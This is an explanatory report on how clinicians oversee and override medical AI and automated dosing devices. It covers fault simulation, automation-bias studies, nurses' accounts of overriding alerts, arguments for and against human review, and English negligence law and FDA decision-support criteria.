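Each simulated fault needs a matching emergency, just as the impossible engineering problems were paired with solvable ones. If researchers simulate a loose line that makes blood pressure appear to fall to 40 mmHg, they should also simulate a patient whose pressure has actually fallen that low.

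A simulation is only as good as its model, and designers can accidentally test a controller against the same assumptions they used to build it. The FDA notes that the testing model will generally differ from the design model and may include more of the body's responses. It also recommends comparing the model's predictions with data not used to develop it. The final draft of IEC's amendment requires manufacturers to justify their patient model and describe its uncertainty.

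In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real controller and pump treat a simulated patient. The test system measures what the pump delivers, and a signal generator sends the patient's simulated response back to the sensor. This can expose faults that a purely virtual test leaves out, such as a pump that starts slowly or a cable that loses data. The test equipment can add its own delays, which researchers have to measure and allow for.

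Neither method can test a fault that nobody thought to include. Designers of a glucose controller might simulate noise, drift and pressure on the sensor but forget about paracetamol. Incident reports and recalls are a good place to find more faults to test. The FDA also recommends collecting data during clinical studies on what happens when a device enters its fallback mode.

Many fallback modes end with a person taking over, so that person's response needs testing too. A controller may stop at the right moment and display a clear warning, but the patient could still be harmed if the nurse trusts the false reading or doesn't know how to take over. If the instructions rely on users to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, the FDA wants user testing to show that this is adequate protection. It also suggests that training include practice with automation failures and missing alarms.

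## Whose decision stands when clinician and machine disagree

Suppose software receives a potassium result of 6.4 mmol/L and prepares to give insulin and glucose. The doctor at the bedside thinks the sample was bad and wants to send another before treating. She can override the software only if she notices the planned treatment in time and has the authority and the means to stop it. Her override will help the patient only if she has information the software lacks, such as how long the tube sat before testing.

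A useful override requires all of these conditions to hold, so small weaknesses in each compound. If noticing, knowing and being able to act each had a hypothetical, independent 80% chance, a useful override would happen only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### Noticing in time

FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on 29 January 2026, describes two errors that automation bias can cause. A clinician may follow incorrect advice, or fail to act because the system gave no prompt. Giving unnecessary insulin for the false potassium reading of 6.4 would be the first kind of error. A falsely normal potassium could lead to the second, because a doctor who relied on warnings would not receive one and so would not act.

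The FDA says in its guidance that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. This is plausible, but the FDA cites only one paper to support it, from a 2004 aerospace conference.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested more directly whether doctors would stop unsafe AI advice. Some of the team had worked on an earlier assessment of the AI Clinician's safety, by Festor and colleagues with researchers at the University of York. In the new study, 38 intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse.

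The doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. A screen then showed advice, with explanations, that supposedly came from an AI system. The doctor chose the doses again and said whether they would stop the advised treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The researchers wrote the advice themselves. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe labels when other doctors tried the cases beforehand.

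Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where doctors only asked for a senior opinion. At the 83% rate, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. Doctors with at least five years of intensive care experience did not stop significantly more unsafe recommendations than junior doctors.

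The conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure, chose their own doses before seeing the advice, and had to consider explicitly whether to block it. The unsafe doses were also extreme. The detection rate could be lower on a busy ward.

The study also tested wrong advice given alongside correct patient measurements, so a doctor could recognise the danger by comparing the two. That comparison may not help when a reading is false, because the advice may fit it perfectly. In Patel's simulation, where more insulin was a reasonable response to the false glucose reading, only 2 of 20 staff found the cause.

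Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest another difficulty. The doctors looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look significantly more at its explanations. They also did not return to the chart or the monitor to find out why the advice was odd. They may not have needed to, since they had already examined the patient. But someone who suspects a false potassium result has to go back to the patient and the earlier results, where the clues are.

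### Knowing something the software does not

Staff switched a boy's insulin pump to manual because he was on intravenous paracetamol, information that the pump's controller had no way to receive. The override was successful, but one case can't show how often such overrides help.

Larger studies can compare patients whose clinicians follow a dosing rule with patients whose clinicians depart from it. Van Spall and colleagues (2012) did this for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and needs regular dose changes based on a blood test. They compared doctors' doses for about 6,000 patients in an international trial with the doses a simple rule would have given. For every 10-point increase in the share of a centre's doses that matched the rule, patients spent about 6 percentage points more time in the target range and had a combined rate of strokes, other clots and major bleeding that was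 about 8% lower.

The doctors' departures from the rule therefore seem to have done more harm than good on average. The evidence is not conclusive, because centres that dosed consistently may have given better care in other ways, and the confidence interval for the 8% reduction extended to zero. The rule was also simple arithmetic, not a computer system that doctors had to override. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that clinical judgement improves a dose.

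An average can also hide useful overrides. A doctor might change a warfarin dose because she feels uneasy or because the laboratory has reported a clotted sample, but only the second reason involves new information. A better trial would record the reason for each override and compare outcomes by reason.

Clinicians have information that software lacks. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that most models analyse electronic records. Those records may not show how a patient is walking or answering questions, which could help a doctor decide whether to trust a potassium result of 6.4.

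### Having the authority to act

Nurses are often the first to doubt a machine, but they may need someone else's permission to ignore it. Several nurses described this problem to Scientific American. These are their own accounts, and nobody has independently checked what would otherwise have happened to the patients.

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was in an emergency department when the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys might not cope with the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse still told him to give the fluids because of the alert, but he refused.

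A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart believes this prevented a life-threatening complication. He had noticed the problem in time and knew something the alert apparently did not account for, but the plan changed only because someone with more authority happened to be nearby. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

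Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, yet staff must assess every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente, which runs the hospital, said that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its tools. An alarm that is right half the time would be unusually good for a rare problem, but it can still do harm if false alarms take nurses away from sicker patients.

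Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, said that a wearable monitor on her ward sent vague alerts about changes in vital signs. She often followed them up and found nothing. According to Beebe, nurses detected deterioration in the sickest patients much sooner than the device did. UC Davis Health stopped using it after a trial of about a year and said that its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

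These nurses had reason to remember the alerts that were wrong. A nurse who ignored a correct alert might never learn of the mistake, or might be less willing to tell a journalist about it.

Colleagues can also talk a clinician out of a good override. In the intensive care simulation, the nurse tried three times to change each doctor's mind about one of the unsafe recommendations. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted advice they had intended to override.

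### The medical associations' position

The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians (ACP) both want AI to support doctors rather than act alone. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasize this. The ACP says AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision-making, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

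On this view, the doctor's decision about the potassium result stands. The software can show her the reading of 6.4 and recommend insulin, but she can send another sample before treating the patient. This uses what she knows about him and means someone can explain the decision to him.

Giving the clinician the final decision doesn't ensure that she will be right. The staff who treated Keith, the patient with the wrong flush bag, had full authority over his insulin and gave it because they believed the readings. Final authority protects a patient from a false reading only if the clinician has some way to discover that the reading is false.

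### The case against human review

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued the opposite in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. They believe that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who correct its work are likely to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

Two of the four have commercial interests in this outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

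Emanuel and his co-authors rely mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better. In an example from epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors who used it had 76%. Emanuel and his co-authors suggest two causes: experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate, and people who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to check it.

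In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone, but that doesn't mean they did worse.

Simple arithmetic shows how review could do harm. Let *e* be the share of the software's advice that is unsafe, *h* the share of unsafe advice that doctors stop, and *f* the share of safe advice that they stop. Let *c* be the harm from stopping safe advice, as a fraction of the harm from letting unsafe advice through. Review helps when

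*h* × *e* > *c* × *f* × (1 − *e*).

The doctors in the simulation stopped 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice. If stopping safe advice were as harmful as letting unsafe advice through (*c* = 1), review at those rates would help only if more than about 26% of the advice were unsafe. If stopping safe advice were a tenth as harmful, the threshold would be about 3%.

The lower threshold is probably closer to the truth for sepsis, because a doctor who rejects a safe dose usually replaces it with another reasonable one. But as the software improves, it becomes more likely that most of the decisions reviewers interrupt will be good ones. The associations' position doesn't answer this objection. The objection is a reason to measure *f* as well as *h*, and to show reviewers only cases where they are likely to help.

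The evidence for the essay's broader claim is less convincing. Nearly all of it comes from written cases and simulations, as epocrates notes, and these usually present test results as facts. The essay also cites the trial of a voice assistant that adjusted insulin, but clinicians had written the assistant's dosing rules. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

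For the man with a potassium of 6.4, the argument favours the software only if evaluations that include false lab results have shown it to be better than doctors at this particular decision, not just at choosing treatment when the results are correct.

### Dividing the cases between them

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose a compromise they call autonomous decision support. The software decides some cases alone, leaves others entirely to a clinician, and gives advice on the rest. One of the researchers works for the company Histofy.

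The division depends on six factors:

- the type of task
- the patient's history and other results
- how serious the decision is
- the software's confidence in its answer
- the errors the software tends to make
- the errors people tend to make

The researchers apply the idea to large bowel biopsies, of which about 30% to 40% are normal. Software could report some of the normal biopsies without a pathologist and refer abnormal ones to a pathologist, even when it was confident about them, because decisions about abnormal biopsies matter more. In an earlier study they cite, a similar division of scans improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with radiologists working without AI.

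Jia and colleagues consider radiology and pathology better suited to this approach than intensive care, where patients vary greatly and treatment needs constant adjustment. Emanuel and colleagues think radiology still works best with people and AI together. Both views could be right if software handled only the clearly normal scans.

Under this approach, the potassium of 6.4 would go to the doctor, because the decision is serious and burst cells are a known cause of error. That is sensible. But designers would be tempted to let the software handle a routine result of 4.0 alone, and if the true value were 3.0, nobody would look at it. Designers could reduce this danger by using the patient's history, for example by sending a doctor the results of everyone who takes a diuretic.

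The software's confidence would not help much. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are often overconfident, and confidence in a treatment doesn't show whether the test result it is based on is accurate.

### Different kinds of disagreement

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue that no single rule can settle all these conflicts. They criticise three rules that others have proposed: the doctor defers to the AI, the doctor overrules it, or a second doctor decides. Each is sometimes appropriate, but they think one must first establish what kind of disagreement it is.

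In one hypothetical case, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of a drug that prevents clotting, because similar patients did well on it. The doctor prefers to give no drug and watch closely, partly because the patient is stable and worried about bleeding. Studies of such small clots have mixed results, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. Both recommendations may be partly right, and the disagreement may be useful because it makes the doctor examine her reasons.

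The potassium case begins with a different kind of disagreement, about whether the man's potassium is dangerously high. A fresh sample can usually settle that. Asking a second doctor would help less if that doctor only read the same number. Deferring to the software would be a mistake if its only evidence was the disputed result.

If the new sample also reads 6.4, the doctor and the software might still disagree about whether to give insulin at once or treat the cause more slowly. This is more like the disagreement about the clot, because it depends on how they weigh the risks and on what the patient wants. If a system displays only "give insulin", it is hard to tell whether the doctor doubts the reading or the treatment. A better display would show the reading, the reasons for believing it and the treatment separately.

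### Who answers for the harm

English law does not make a doctor liable just because a decision turned out badly. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the two leading cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) requires this opinion to have a logical basis.

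If the doctor rejected the software's plan and the man's heart stopped because his potassium really was 6.4, a court would consider whether the delay was reasonable. She could defend waiting a few minutes for a heart tracing and a rapid repeat test much more easily than ignoring the result until morning. If she followed the software and the insulin harmed him, the court would consider whether a competent doctor would have doubted the reading.

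Whose decision should stand is harder to settle when software outperforms the average doctor. Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use demonstrably superior machines for some diagnoses. But Berz argues that a duty to use or rely on AI requires more than better statistics: an institution must have validated and endorsed the system, and doctors must have enough information to judge both the system and its individual outputs.

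Her proposal would move some of the burden from doctors to the people who design, approve and endorse these systems, though doctors would remain responsible for the decision at the bedside. This seems fair for false readings, because doctors can't reasonably answer for a sensor fault that the screen gives them no way to discover. They can still answer for ignoring a clear warning about the sample.

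Records could decide such a case. The patient normally has to prove that the doctor was negligent and that the negligence caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody can explain what the software did. Berz argues that courts may draw unfavourable conclusions about a party that fails to keep or disclose information it controlled. A manufacturer that logs each reading and dose can therefore defend itself more easily, as can a doctor who writes down why she rejected the software's advice. Courts already expect an explanation when a doctor departs from an established protocol.

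These rules suit a doctor who can accept or reject advice, but they are a poor fit for an insulin pump that doses a sleeping patient, because no clinician makes the decision. Berz notes that early legal writing treated AI as a replacement for people and so focused on manufacturers. She thinks this approach doesn't suit most medical AI, because a professional still assesses its output, but it suits the pump better. Her analysis covers English law, and courts elsewhere may divide responsibility differently.

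### Software a clinician can review

In the United States, whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning affects how the FDA regulates it. Since 2016, the law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's January guidance explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from a test or sensor.
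2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, recorded test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

The examples in the guidance show where the FDA draws the line. Software in the second and third rows must also meet the fourth criterion to escape regulation:

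| What the software does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Turns an analyser's electrical signal into a potassium level | Yes |
| Flags a low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | No |
| Offers a doctor several intravenous fluids based on daily blood tests | No |
| Checks glucose sensor readings every 30 minutes and warns a clinician of possible lows | Yes |
| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient | Yes |

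Software that gives insulin on its own for a potassium of 6.4 falls outside the exemption because it replaces the doctor's judgement. Software that recommends the doctor give insulin immediately would probably also be a device. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Software that lists possible causes of a mildly raised potassium for the doctor to consider later might be exempt.

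The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead of the third. Software for urgent decisions therefore remains regulated even if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate.

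For exempt software, the FDA recommends that the output show the clinician any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. This could help with a potassium of 6.4 if the patient's last result was 4.2, but it would do little for a false 4.0, which nobody would consider unexpected. Like the agency's guidance on closed-loop devices, these recommendations are not binding.

The exemption also depends on whether a clinician can review the reasoning, but doctors don't always do so. In the intensive care simulation, doctors did not look at the on-screen explanations more when the advice was unsafe. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that their software meets the fourth criterion. Those tests would be more informative if they included a few believable false results and measured how many the clinicians found.
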